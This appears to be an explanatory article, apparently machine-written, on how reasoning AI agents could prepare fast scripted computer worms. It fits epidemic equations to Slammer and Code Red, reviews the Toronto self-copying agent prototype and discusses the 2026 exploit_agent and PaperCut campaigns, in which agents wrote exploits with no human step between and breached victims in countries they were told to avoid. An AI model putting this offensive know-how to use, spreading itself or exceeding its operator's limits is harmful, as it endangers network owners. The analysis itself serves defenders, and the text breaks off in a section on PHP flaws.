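# Fast scripted worms prepared and released by reasoning AI agents

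## The parts of the combined design

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. People have written worms since the 1970s, and the fastest have spread across the internet in minutes. By late 2026 AI systems could do much of the technical work of making a worm, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, but they work slowly compared with a worm. In the combined design, an attacker uses an AI system to write a worm and choose when to release it. The worm itself contains no AI, so it spreads at the speed of ordinary software.

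### Worms, flaws and patches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines a worm as a self-replicating, self-contained program that usually runs without any action by a user. A virus also replicates, but it does so by inserting copies of itself into other programs or files, and it often lies idle until someone opens one. A Trojan horse does not replicate; it looks harmless and does its damage once someone has installed it. The guide separates worms that spread by mass email from "network service worms", which get in through a flaw in a service that a machine offers to the network. Only network service worms matter here, because they spread without waiting for a person to do anything.

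Real malware often mixes these types, and Souppaya and Scarfone advise against spending much time on classification during an incident.

The flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use. According to the engineering association IEEE, harm also requires an attacker able to use the weakness and a path to reach it. An exploit is the code, data or commands that turn the weakness into an attack. It typically gives the attacker unauthorised access, higher privileges or the power to run any code on the machine, according to IEEE's *Exploit*. Attackers may know of a vulnerability for some time before any of them has a working exploit. Security analysts use the term time-to-exploit for the number of days from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in attacks. The number is negative when the attacks came first.

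A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a flaw. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* treats patches and upgrades as the only responses that completely remove a vulnerability without also removing functionality. It also lists many reasons why machines go unpatched. The vendor may need days, weeks or months to produce a patch, or may have stopped supporting the product. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, or install more urgent patches first. Some regulated equipment cannot be changed until it is recertified.

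Publishing a patch also helps attackers, since anyone can compare the software before and after the change and work out what the flaw was. Just after disclosure, attackers therefore have a strong hint while most machines still have the flaw. A fresh vulnerability here means a flaw that is either undisclosed or so recently disclosed that most affected machines lack the patch. A worm's vulnerable pool is the set of machines it can reach and infect, and the pool shrinks as people install patches.

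The last term, reasoning agent, means a language model inside a larger program that lets it act. A language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and it produces text in reply to text. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a core that reasons over what it observes, a memory that keeps discoveries from one step to the next, and tools for operating other machines. The agent makes a plan, tries a step, looks at the result and revises the plan, and it may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

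### Fast scripts and slow agents

Scripted worms, whose behaviour is fixed in advance, are usually described as faster but less flexible than reasoning agents. Guan and colleagues call the scripted method "encoded logic", in which the worm's author prepares a chain of steps that works only when the target looks as expected. Such a worm may carry a large library of exploits and try them all, but it will not reinterpret an ambiguous result or devise an attack that its author never wrote. This has greatly helped defenders, because the worm can exploit only a finite list of flaws, and patching them all protects a machine from it.

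AI agents are slower than scripted worms, but they can handle weaknesses that differ from one machine to the next, including some that are not software bugs. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team behind the paper by Guan and colleagues, gives the examples of a reused password and a badly configured database, which no patch covers, in an interview with the news agency AFP (The Standard, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, 2026). Slammer, a scripted worm of 2003, infected about 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The Toronto team's prototype, which reasons afresh at each target, needed seven days to copy itself to about 20 of 33 machines on a test network. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimate that each copy of a worm running on household gadgets would probably take days to make the next, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading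 Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

This comparison is correct about what happens when the program meets a new machine, but it leaves out any thinking done earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that working out an attack takes two days, copying a finished program to the next machine takes one minute, and the number of infected machines doubles with each round. Twenty rounds turn one infected machine into about a million. If every copy must work out its own attack, this takes about forty days. If an agent works out the attack once, before release, it takes two days and twenty minutes, and only the twenty minutes come after release. Real outbreaks slow down as uninfected machines become scarce, but the thinking time still does not grow with the number of rounds.

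Worm authors have always planned slowly and then released a script that runs fast. An agent could change how long the planning takes, how much skill it requires of the person behind it, and how often someone has the resources to do it.

The attacker loses some flexibility by using a script, which can infect only machines that have the flaw the agent chose, in roughly the configuration the agent expected. A machine with a weak password but without that flaw is safe from the script, though it might not be safe from an agent working on it directly. The contrast between inflexible scripts and flexible agents therefore still holds in a weaker form, because the combined design can adapt until release but not afterwards. Whether an attack can adapt at a given stage depends on whether the agent or the script is carrying out that stage.

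### Four phases

| Phase | What is at work | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The agent | One day to several days |
| Choice of moment | The agent, the person directing it, or both | Minutes to decide; hours or days if they wait |
| First wave | The script alone | Minutes to hours |
| Follow-up | The agent, if it can still reach infected machines | Hours to days |

Some evidence supports the times for preparation and the first wave. The times for the other two phases are estimates based on how agents work, and a particular case could fall well outside them.

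In preparation, the agent studies a vulnerability, produces an exploit, checks that it works and puts it into a program that spreads by itself. The evidence is mainly about producing the exploit. In August 2026, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Researchers had working exploits made with AI within a day, according to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026), a Spanish account of a report by Google's threat intelligence group. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026), a Japanese account of the same report, dates a mass attack to four days after disclosure, by someone who appears to have used language models to develop and test the code. Both accounts describe a campaign against many organisations, but neither mentions code that copied itself from victim to victim. Turning a working exploit into a dependable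 worm takes extra work, and the PaperCut case doesn't show how much.

Google's analysts also found a set of cooperating agents that compares popular web applications before and after a patch, drafts an exploit and runs it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that no human takes part between those steps.

Once the worm is ready, there is a short phase in which the moment of release is chosen. Waiting hurts the attacker because the number of vulnerable machines falls as they are patched. This phase can be very short even with a human planner. The 2004 Witty worm appeared about a day after the flaw it used was disclosed. Papernot points out that a person launches the agent, however independently it behaves afterward, and that this person may keep the decision to release the worm or hand it to the agent. For a defender, the main difference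 is the delay, since an agent with permission to release the worm need not wait for anyone to read and approve its results.

The next part is the first wave, the minutes or hours in which the worm spreads through most of its vulnerable pool. IEEE describes a single released worm as able to infect thousands of machines within minutes in favourable conditions, but the 2017 worm WannaCry took days to encrypt hundreds of thousands of systems. At either speed, the script spreads without the agent's help. The agent may be watching, but if it needs hours to understand what has gone wrong, it will often reach its answer after the wave has ended. Cutting the agent off from its language model therefore does nothing to slow a worm that is already spreading, though it would have been useful a day earlier.

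Follow-up is the agent's work after releasing the worm, which can include reading results, repairing a script that failed on some machines, or preparing a different exploit for machines the first one could not infect. This work requires reasoning, so it takes about as long as reasoning usually does. It also depends on an update channel, which is any path the attacker can use to send new instructions to infected machines. Without one, the agent can still write another worm but has to release it from outside the infected machines.

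The phases help distinguish the combined design from two similar threats. A reasoning worm consults a language model at each target to decide how to attack it, whereas the worm in the combined design follows steps that the agent chose before release. Malware that calls a model while it runs needs access to that model throughout the attack, whereas the scripted worm needs no model after release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an example of such malware, an attack agent that Symantec's researchers captured in 2026.

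### Spreading in minutes and lasting for weeks

People who call a threat like this serious may mean that it would spread too quickly for anyone to step in, or that it would hold on to machines for weeks or months, changing its methods as defenders close off the old ones. These are separate abilities, and an intelligent planner does not guarantee that the combined design would have both.

The worm spreads quickly because its copies don't stop to make decisions, but this also means they can't respond when something changes. They all carry the same exploit, so a patch or network filter that defeats one copy defeats the rest. The agent can prepare only for countermeasures it foresees, and the defenders act after seeing the worm.

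Once a fast wave has infected most of the vulnerable pool, further growth needs a different flaw and another round of preparation. Going by the PaperCut timing, that would take at least a day, and defenders would already be alert. The wave is also likely to be conspicuous. Souppaya and Scarfone contrast an older generation of malware, which spread fast and was easy to notice, with a later one that spreads quietly and slowly to gather information over long periods. Their account doesn't rule out a program that combines the two approaches, but it describes malware from 2013 and earlier, when attackers who wanted long-term access had mostly given up on speed.

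A worm that infects a million machines in an hour will persist on many of them for a long time because their owners are slow, absent or unaware. The remaining copies keep running the old script, so they do not adapt. Some worms live only in a machine's memory, so a restart removes them until the machine is reinfected. Leftover infections help the attacker adapt only if the agent can learn which machines it still holds and send them something new, and if defenders have not blocked the path between them, and a fast spread does not ensure any of these conditions.

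A slow worm may also be hard to stamp out. Anthropic's researchers expect this of a reasoning worm on household devices, because there would be no central switch to turn off.

A combined design could be very costly even if it released only one wave and never adapted. NotPetya, another 2017 worm, used a fixed set of exploits and caused over $10 billion in damage, according to a figure that Guan and colleagues cite. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, an expert survey by the research organisation GovAI, asked how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause that much damage or more in 2026. The median probability roughly tripled when respondents assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available. The sample was small, and GovAI attaches high uncertainty to the numbers. The estimates also concern only damage, and a single wave that never adapts could be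 enough to cause that much.

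## Estimating how fast a worm spreads, with and without reasoning

The simple equation epidemiologists use for a disease that spreads at random through a fixed population also describes scripted worms well. It estimates how long the first wave will last from the number of vulnerable machines and one measured growth rate. It also works for the combined design, because the script runs alone during the first wave. It fits a reasoning worm badly, for reasons that explain much of the difference in speed between reasoning and scripted worms.

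### The epidemic equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the equation to Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable pool, running from 0 to 1, and let t be time. Then

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

The left side is the rate at which the infected share grows. The right side includes i because every infected machine attacks others. The factor (1 − i) is the share still uninfected, and it slows the worm as more of its attempts land on machines it has already infected.

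K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and infect per unit of time at the start, when almost no other machines are infected. It equals the number of attempts a copy makes per unit of time multiplied by the share that reach a vulnerable machine. If a copy makes 1,000 attempts an hour and one in 500 succeeds, K is 2 per hour.

The solution is

i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

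where T is the moment at which the worm holds half the pool. The curve is S-shaped. Well before T the worm grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. After T it levels off towards the whole pool.

Rearranging the solution shows that a worm takes roughly (ln N + 2.2) / K to spread from one infected machine to 90 per cent of a pool of N machines. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a pool ten times as large adds only 3.3 doublings to the spread for a given K.

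The equation assumes that the pool stays the same size, that every copy attacks at the same rate, that any machine can reach any other, and that nobody repairs machines while the worm spreads. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Staniford and his colleagues ignore patching during the outbreak, machines that people switch off at night, and spread inside private networks behind firewalls.

Nobody can count infected machines across the whole internet during an outbreak, so researchers estimate K by monitoring a small part of it. A worm that picks addresses at random is equally likely to hit the monitored network from any infected machine, so the rate of incoming probes (attempts to contact a machine) is proportional to the number of copies. A count of distinct attacking addresses is less useful early on, because it lags behind the outbreak while new copies take time to reach the monitored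 network.

### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. A patch had been available since the previous July. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 (±1) seconds in the first minute. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, which they considered a minimum.

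A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives a K of about 0.082 per second, or 4.9 per minute. Moore and colleagues put the initial compromise rate at 7 per minute, which is about the number of doublings in a minute (60 divided by 8.5). A K of 7 per minute would mean a doubling about every six seconds, so it is safer to calculate K from the doubling time.

The average copy sent about 4,000 probes a second in the early phase, which gives a second estimate of K. Slammer chose from about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines about one probe in 57,000 would find a target. Multiplying the probe rate by that chance gives a K of 0.07 per second and a doubling time of ten seconds. About 88,000 vulnerable machines would give the measured 8.5 seconds, which fits the researchers' view that the true number was higher than they could count.

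The formula gives the time to 90 per cent. The logarithm of 75,000 is 11.2, adding 2.2 gives 13.4, and dividing by 0.082 per second gives about 164 seconds, or under three minutes.

Slammer actually took longer, mainly because it filled up the network links it was using, though it still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Total probing stopped growing after about three minutes, at some 55 million probes a second. It would have reached 300 million if all 75,000 copies had kept up 4,000 probes a second. Copies at the same site shared one connection to the outside, and some networks failed under the load, so each new infection added less and less probing. As a result, K, which the equation holds constant, fell as the outbreak grew.

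A rough correction is to let the worm grow according to the equation until it sends 55 million probes a second in total, then hold that rate constant. Each remaining vulnerable machine then receives a probe about once every 78 seconds, and the worm infects 90 per cent of vulnerable machines after roughly five minutes. Probes lost on overloaded links could account for some of the difference between this estimate and the ten-minute figure. That figure is also an upper limit, since the monitors could not date individual infections. The most accurate record, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, stopped 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, about when the worm would have nearly finished spreading according to the simple equation.

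Defenders began filtering the traffic after Slammer had infected almost everything it could, so it made little difference to them whether the true time was five minutes or ten.

### Code Red

*The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute. Slammer spread about a hundred times faster but probably infected fewer machines.

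Code Red and Slammer both picked addresses at random, but different things limited their speed, as *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains. A copy of Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and it spent most of its time waiting. Slammer fitted into a single message that needed no answer, so a copy could send messages as fast as its machine's connection allowed.

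The two published growth rates for Code Red differ. Staniford and his co-authors obtained a K of 1.8 per hour, or a doubling every 23 minutes, from the probes arriving at one organisation. The Slammer researchers give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, or a K of about 1.1 per hour. In the equation, growth is fastest at the halfway point, where it equals N × K / 4. With 359,000 machines, that is about 2,700 infections a minute for the higher K and 1,700 for the lower one, so the observed peak of over 2,000 fits the higher K better. The timing also fits the higher K better. From a start at 10:00 UTC, the worm reaches 90 per cent shortly after 18:00 with the higher K and at about 23:20 with the lower one. Staniford's group found that the number of copies stopped rising a few hours before midnight UTC, the time at which the worm was programmed to stop spreading. The check is not decisive,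 because one of the main monitors stopped recording close to the peak.

| Outbreak | Doubling time | K | Time from one machine to 90%, by the equation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 4.9 per minute | Just under 3 minutes | Over 90% within 10 minutes |
| Code Red, July 2001, higher estimate | 23 minutes | 1.8 per hour | About 8 hours | 359,000 machines in about 13 hours, levelling off before the end |
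| Code Red, July 2001, lower estimate | 37 minutes | 1.1 per hour | About 13 hours | Same outbreak |

Even the better estimate does not match the outbreak all the way to its peak. Moore and Shannon attribute this mismatch to the midnight cutoff and to people repairing or disconnecting machines during the day.

### The fifteen-minute worm

Before Slammer appeared, Staniford and colleagues warned of what they called a Warhol worm, which would infect most or all vulnerable machines in "a few minutes to perhaps an hour". The name refers to the remark, usually attributed to Andy Warhol, that everyone will have fifteen minutes of fame. People now often use the term for a worm that finishes spreading within fifteen minutes.

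According to the formula, a worm must double every 46 seconds or faster to reach 90 per cent of 75,000 machines in fifteen minutes, and every 39 seconds or faster to reach the same share of a million. Slammer spread easily fast enough, even after its own traffic had congested the network links. Code Red was at least thirty times too slow.

Slammer's author had no AI, yet the worm spread nearly as fast as the networks of 2003 allowed. A worm written by an agent would face the same kind of limit. Networks are faster now, but an agent could do little to shorten a wave that already takes minutes, and a somewhat slower wave would not help defenders who depend on people to respond.

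### What preparation can change

An attacker with time to prepare might start with more than one infected machine. Starting from 100 instead of one skips the first 6.6 doublings, since 2 to the power 6.6 is about 100. For Slammer, that saves 56 seconds and cuts the time to 90 per cent from about 164 seconds to 108, but the total number of machines infected stays the same. For a worm as slow as Code Red, the same head start saves two and a half to four hours, which could matter to defenders. A given head start always saves the same number of doublings, so it saves the least time for the fastest worms.

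The size of the vulnerable pool matters more, because it affects both the speed and the final damage. If twice as many machines have the flaw, each attempt is twice as likely to find one, so K doubles. If full links had not slowed it, Slammer with a pool of 150,000 machines would have doubled every 4.25 seconds and infected 90 per cent of the pool in under a minute and a half. It would also have infected twice as many machines in total.

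Code Red is a real example. Some machines with wrongly set clocks kept the worm alive after July, and the same program broke out again on 1 August 2001. K was then about 0.7 per hour, down from 1.8. Since the code was unchanged, Staniford's group concluded that the pool had shrunk to a little under 40 per cent of its earlier size in eleven days. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy also attribute the smaller second outbreak to patching, but they counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day, 77 per cent of the July total. The address counts suggest a much smaller fall than the change in K does. Home machines often change address and so appear twice in such counts, but Moore and colleagues treat this as a serious problem only over periods longer than a day. The pool certainly shrank, but these figures don't show by how much.

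An agent would therefore affect the first wave mainly by changing when the worm is released. Code Red's fast version appeared 23 days after Microsoft published the patch for the flaw it used, and Slammer about six months after its patch. A worm released within a few days of a patch would have a higher K and more machines to infect. How soon an agent could have a worm ready is a separate estimate.

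Fast worms also make flaws in less common software more dangerous. The Slammer researchers argue that a worm like Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. With K reduced in proportion to the pool, the equation gives about nine minutes. Pools of this size or smaller were once thought unlikely to sustain a worm, because random attempts would so rarely find a vulnerable machine, but the researchers argue that high-speed worms have ended that protection. If agents make it easier to prepare exploits for software that few attackers used to bother with, defenders can rely even less on a product being obscure.

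### A worm that reasons at each target

The Toronto prototype is the best available evidence on worms that reason as they spread. Guan and colleagues ran it fifteen times, for seven days each, on a closed network of 33 virtual machines. Each run began with one copy of the worm, with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. The worm used an openly available language model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

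On average the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies went seven generations deep, and the average was about five. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified gives the larger figure.

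The worm took about five days to reach half the network. In the epidemic equation, going from one machine to half of 33 in five days means a doubling time of one day, and by the seventh day the worm should have held about 80 per cent of the network, but it held 62 per cent. Growth in the equation also speeds up until half the pool is infected, whereas the average curve in the experiment rose in a roughly straight line and then flattened. Guan and his co-authors attribute the flattening to the size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining machines.

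Growth in the Toronto runs was probably linear partly because the copies did their reasoning on shared hardware. Exponential growth requires every new copy to add its own capacity to attack. Each copy of Slammer did, because it used the network connection of the machine it had infected. In the Toronto runs, all the copies used a shared bank of GPUs that could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, so a growing number of copies had to share the same reasoning capacity. The first version of Code Red, which appeared a week before the fast one, also grew linearly and never infected many machines. A bug made every copy try the same addresses in the same order, so later copies mostly repeated the work of earlier ones.

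A reasoning worm outside the laboratory could increase its capacity by capturing machines with GPUs. The Toronto team tested that step separately, on machines where the worm already had administrator access, and the worm installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. When the copy did not need its own model, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded. Five of the 33 machines in the network stood in for GPU machines. If a real network had a similar proportion, most new copies would increase the demand for reasoning without adding capacity.

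### What deliberation costs and what it buys

Even with unlimited hardware, reasoning at each target would keep K low. The prototype needed hundreds of calls to its language model for each target and still often failed. It identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of attempts and gained administrator control in 44 per cent. Two thirds of the failures to gain control came from errors in the attack code, even though the approach was right. In another quarter, the worm identified the type of weakness but not its location on the machine. Once it had control, it copied itself successfully 88 per cent of the time.

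These rates limit growth. Multiplying 44 per cent by 88 per cent gives a success rate of about 39 per cent for a whole attempt. If, for illustration, an attempt takes twelve hours and each copy makes one attempt at a time, K cannot exceed 0.8 per day, and the number of infected machines cannot double faster than about once every 21 hours, however fast the network is. Slammer succeeded far less often per attempt, but each copy made thousands of attempts a second.

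In one run, which the team left out of its results, much of this work became unnecessary because the researchers had accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing the administrator passwords for the test machines. The copies found the passwords and shared them, and the worm spread much faster than in the other runs. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had missed, which used the same passwords to start a second surge. A single accident is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that deliberation at each target was the main thing slowing the worm. It also illustrates the risk of keeping a whole network's passwords in one place, since a worm that finds them can spread without much reasoning.

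Reasoning slows the worm but lets it infect more kinds of machines, so in the equation K is smaller and N is larger. The test network mixed several versions of Linux and Windows, and most of the published software flaws were present on only one machine each. A scripted worm that exploited just one of those flaws would generally have stopped after a single machine. When Guan's team gave each machine equal weight, so that the hard ones with many failed attempts did not dominate, the reasoning worm gained control in 52 per cent of attempts on published flaws and 55 per cent of attempts on general weaknesses such as bad configurations, for which it had no ready-made exploit to copy.

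Three of the machines had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. While the worm was running, the researchers' system gave it published information on the flaws, including public exploit instructions for two of the three, so it did not have to work out the attacks from nothing.

Those two flaws are also of limited use to a network worm by themselves, because they only let someone already on a machine gain higher privileges. The worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on them, and in 13 of 27 on the machine with a flaw that let an attacker in over the network. The combined design depends on flaws that allow entry over the network, so 13 of 27 is the more relevant figure, though it comes from one machine and one small model.

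A failure rate of about half matters much less for the combined design than for a reasoning worm, because an agent that fails before release delays the attacker by some hours, while every failed copy of a reasoning worm slows the outbreak.

### From 33 machines to the internet

Slammer's ten minutes and the Toronto worm's seven days come from such different settings that their ratio means little.

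Every machine in the laboratory had at least one weakness the worm could use. Guan and colleagues call this density artificial and say they did not test whether the worm could find a few vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones. About one address in 57,000 was vulnerable to Slammer. A reasoning worm that spent hours studying each machine before finding it secure would spread far more slowly than the prototype did.

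The laboratory machines ran no antivirus, endpoint detection or active firewall software, and nobody was trying to stop the worm. Every machine could reach every other one, which Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case. In their answers to common questions, they say that even basic segmentation (dividing a network into parts and restricting traffic between them) would substantially limit the worm's reach.

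The shared GPUs also made the reported times too short, because each run started with about as much computing power as a worm that had already captured a few GPU machines. An attacker with a single suitable machine would have started more slowly. Later in a large outbreak, the reported times might instead be too long, because a real worm could keep adding captured GPUs while the laboratory's supply stayed fixed.

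Network size also affects the growth curve. One infected machine needs only five doublings to fill a network of 33, while Slammer needed about sixteen to fill its pool of vulnerable machines. With so few doublings, saturation affects the curve almost from the beginning, and a few hard-to-infect machines can change its shape. A test network of this size also can't reproduce the overloaded links that slowed Slammer or the delay of searching for scarce targets.

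If the rate of one doubling a day did hold across a pool of 75,000 machines, the worm would need about sixteen days to fill it. That estimate assumes that the computing capacity for reasoning grows as fast as the number of copies, that finding targets takes no time, and that the worm spreads for more than two weeks without interference. The last assumption is the least believable, and Guan's team describes the slow pace as an advantage for defenders. They expect that advantage to shrink as hardware gets faster and models make fewer coding errors. The model they tested was also small and already behind the best models of its time.

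## Estimating how soon an agent could have an exploit ready

The danger of the combined design depends partly on how long the agent needs to turn a new vulnerability into an exploit, and the exploit into a worm. Published averages of time-to-exploit mix several things together, so they don't measure this directly. A few attacks from the second half of 2026 are more informative because investigators could time some of the attackers' own work.

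### What time-to-exploit measures

Analysts calculate time-to-exploit from flaws that attackers are known to have used, averaging the time between each flaw's patch or disclosure and the earliest known attack. A well-known series from Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, fell from 63 days in 2018 to zero in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025 (Suzu Labs, *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change*, 2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes the latest value as an estimate and takes it to mean that attackers now routinely use flaws before a patch exists.

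GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* (2026) reports that an attacker tried to exploit a flaw in Citrix NetScaler Gateway, a product that gives staff remote access to company systems, on 24 September 2026, before anyone had disclosed it. If disclosure had followed a week later, the time from disclosure to attempted exploitation would have been minus seven days.

The average can be minus seven days even if attackers first use most flaws after the patch. Suppose they first use eight flaws five days after the patch and two others 55 days before it. The average of the ten is minus seven days, although defenders had five days to patch eight of them.

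Attackers who want to stay hidden are also often behind the large negative values. Analysts call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists. Google Cloud's review of 2025 found that groups linked to China used more zero-days than any other state-sponsored attackers, mainly to keep long-term access to security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. Google attributed only nine of that year's zero-days, out of a total that Suzu Labs puts at 90, to groups that were probably after money. A spy who quietly uses a flaw against three companies can give it a value of minus sixty, but almost all the vulnerable machines are still uncompromised when the patch comes out, and patching still protects them from a later worm.

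Suzu Labs argues that patching cannot be the decisive control for flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. That is true, but we can't tell from the average how many such flaws there are.

Rapid7, another security company, counts from the publication of a flaw to its entry in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. By this measure, the median fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of flaws enter the catalogue very late. CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack, so Rapid7's figures will usually be higher than Mandiant's for the same flaws. The two companies can therefore report figures of 28.5 days and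 minus seven days for the same year without contradicting each other.

### Why the averages do not isolate the effect of AI

Most of the fall in Mandiant's series came before agents could plausibly have caused it. The average had already reached zero in 2024, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. He attributes the great majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

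AI could raise or lower the average. An agent that reads patches quickly would lower it. An agent that makes it easy to attack old, neglected flaws would raise it, since a flaw from 2023 that attackers first use in 2026 adds about a thousand days to the sum. Agents might do both, and the average would then change little while attacks became much more common.

The date of the first attack is uncertain too. Kutscher notes that intruders using one piece of espionage malware stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so investigators may never learn how or when the attacker got in. As organisations keep better records, investigators will find earlier first attacks even if attackers don't get any faster.

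Google's count for 2026 has a related problem. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026), disclosed vulnerabilities and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August, while zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates* (2026) concludes that most of the increase came from flaws that already had patches. But if disclosures and exploits grew at about the same rate, the number of exploits per disclosed flaw hardly changed, and attackers may just have had more flaws to choose from. AI could be behind that too, by helping researchers find flaws.

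None of these series isolates the effect of AI, which would require comparing attackers with and without it on the same flaws from the same starting date.

### An agent that reads patches

The clearest published case of attackers automating the step from patch to exploit is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which appeared on 16 November. Google's analysts found a patch-comparing tool, which they call exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The tool was connected to several language models, some local and some from outside providers, and it worked through new patches continuously. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that Google had seen only partly automated versions of this process as of its previous quarterly report.

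Google also says that flaws that already have a patch suit language models because the model can concentrate on limited material, such as the code before and after the patch, the release notes and published research. Searching for an unknown flaw means analysing far more.

Besides the tool, the server held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. The scripts could explore an internal network, guess passwords, and install web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. They could also remove web shells left by rival attackers. The victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

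Google is confident about what the tool was built to do, but what it achieved is less certain. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, said it was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole chain, from finding a flaw to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gives no number of victims and does not establish that any particular exploit from the tool led to the stolen data. The operator could have obtained some of that data by other means. The article adds that Google sells security products and promotes them alongside these findings.

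The operator's identity is unknown. The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, overstates the evidence, which consists of Russian comments in a configuration file. According to Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026), such comments are not reliable proof of where an operator comes from.

The discovery makes it much more plausible that an agent could go from patch to exploit attempt by itself, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long the agent took. That would require matching a particular patch to a particular break-in.

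### PaperCut: four hours of work, four days after disclosure

The attacks on PaperCut print servers in August and September 2026 provide the missing times. The security company GreyNoise reconstructed one attacker's campaign, and Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) summarises the findings. The attacker, who was probably a Russian speaker, ran hundreds of agents on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before attacking anyone, the attacker built a private test network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut and developed the exploits there while compiling lists of targets.

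| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| Disclosure to working exploits by researchers using AI | Under 24 hours |
| Disclosure to the start of this attacker's campaign | Four days |
| Empty workspace to control of a first real victim | Just under four hours |
| First victim to administrator rights over a whole company network | About two more hours |
| Eleven organisations, once the wider campaign was running | 26 seconds |

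The attacker therefore had not started this project for most of the four days between disclosure and the campaign. If the same person had begun on the day of disclosure and worked at the same speed, the exploit could have been ready that evening, when very few organisations had patched. However, other people had studied the flaws by the fourth day, and the attacker may have used what they published. Someone starting from the patch alone might need longer than four hours, so the researchers' result of under 24 hours is a more cautious guide.

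PaperCut also shows that the official measure has little to do with an agent's speed. Help Net Security reports that PaperCut's makers confirmed in late August that attackers were using the flaws and released emergency patches. This suggests that somebody attacked before a patch existed. The flaws would then count as zero or negative in an average like Mandiant's, even though this attacker's agents began work days later.

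Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that a human attacker still set the campaign's goals and limits and decided what to do with each break-in. In several organisations, nothing further happened for days because the attacker had given no new instructions. The agents also did not follow every instruction. GreyNoise found victims in several of the 28 countries the attacker had told them to avoid, including Russia and Kazakhstan.

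In another operation, which Google described in September, attackers took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to harvest passwords and other credentials after breaking into a cloud account, according to NDTV. The total time is similar, but the attackers did not start from a new flaw, so the case is weak evidence of how long it takes to write an exploit.

### PHP and the exploits that did not work

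The PHP flaws of October 2026 were potentially much more serious, because a large share of the world's websites run on PHP. Researchers found them with the help of AI, and the PHP team released patches on 21 October. Clubic reports that a preliminary version of the corrected code was already circulating online by then, and that both researchers and attackers compared it with the old code to try to write an exploit. If any attacker succeeded before 21 October, the flaws would have a negative time-to-exploit even though the attacker had learned about them from the fix.

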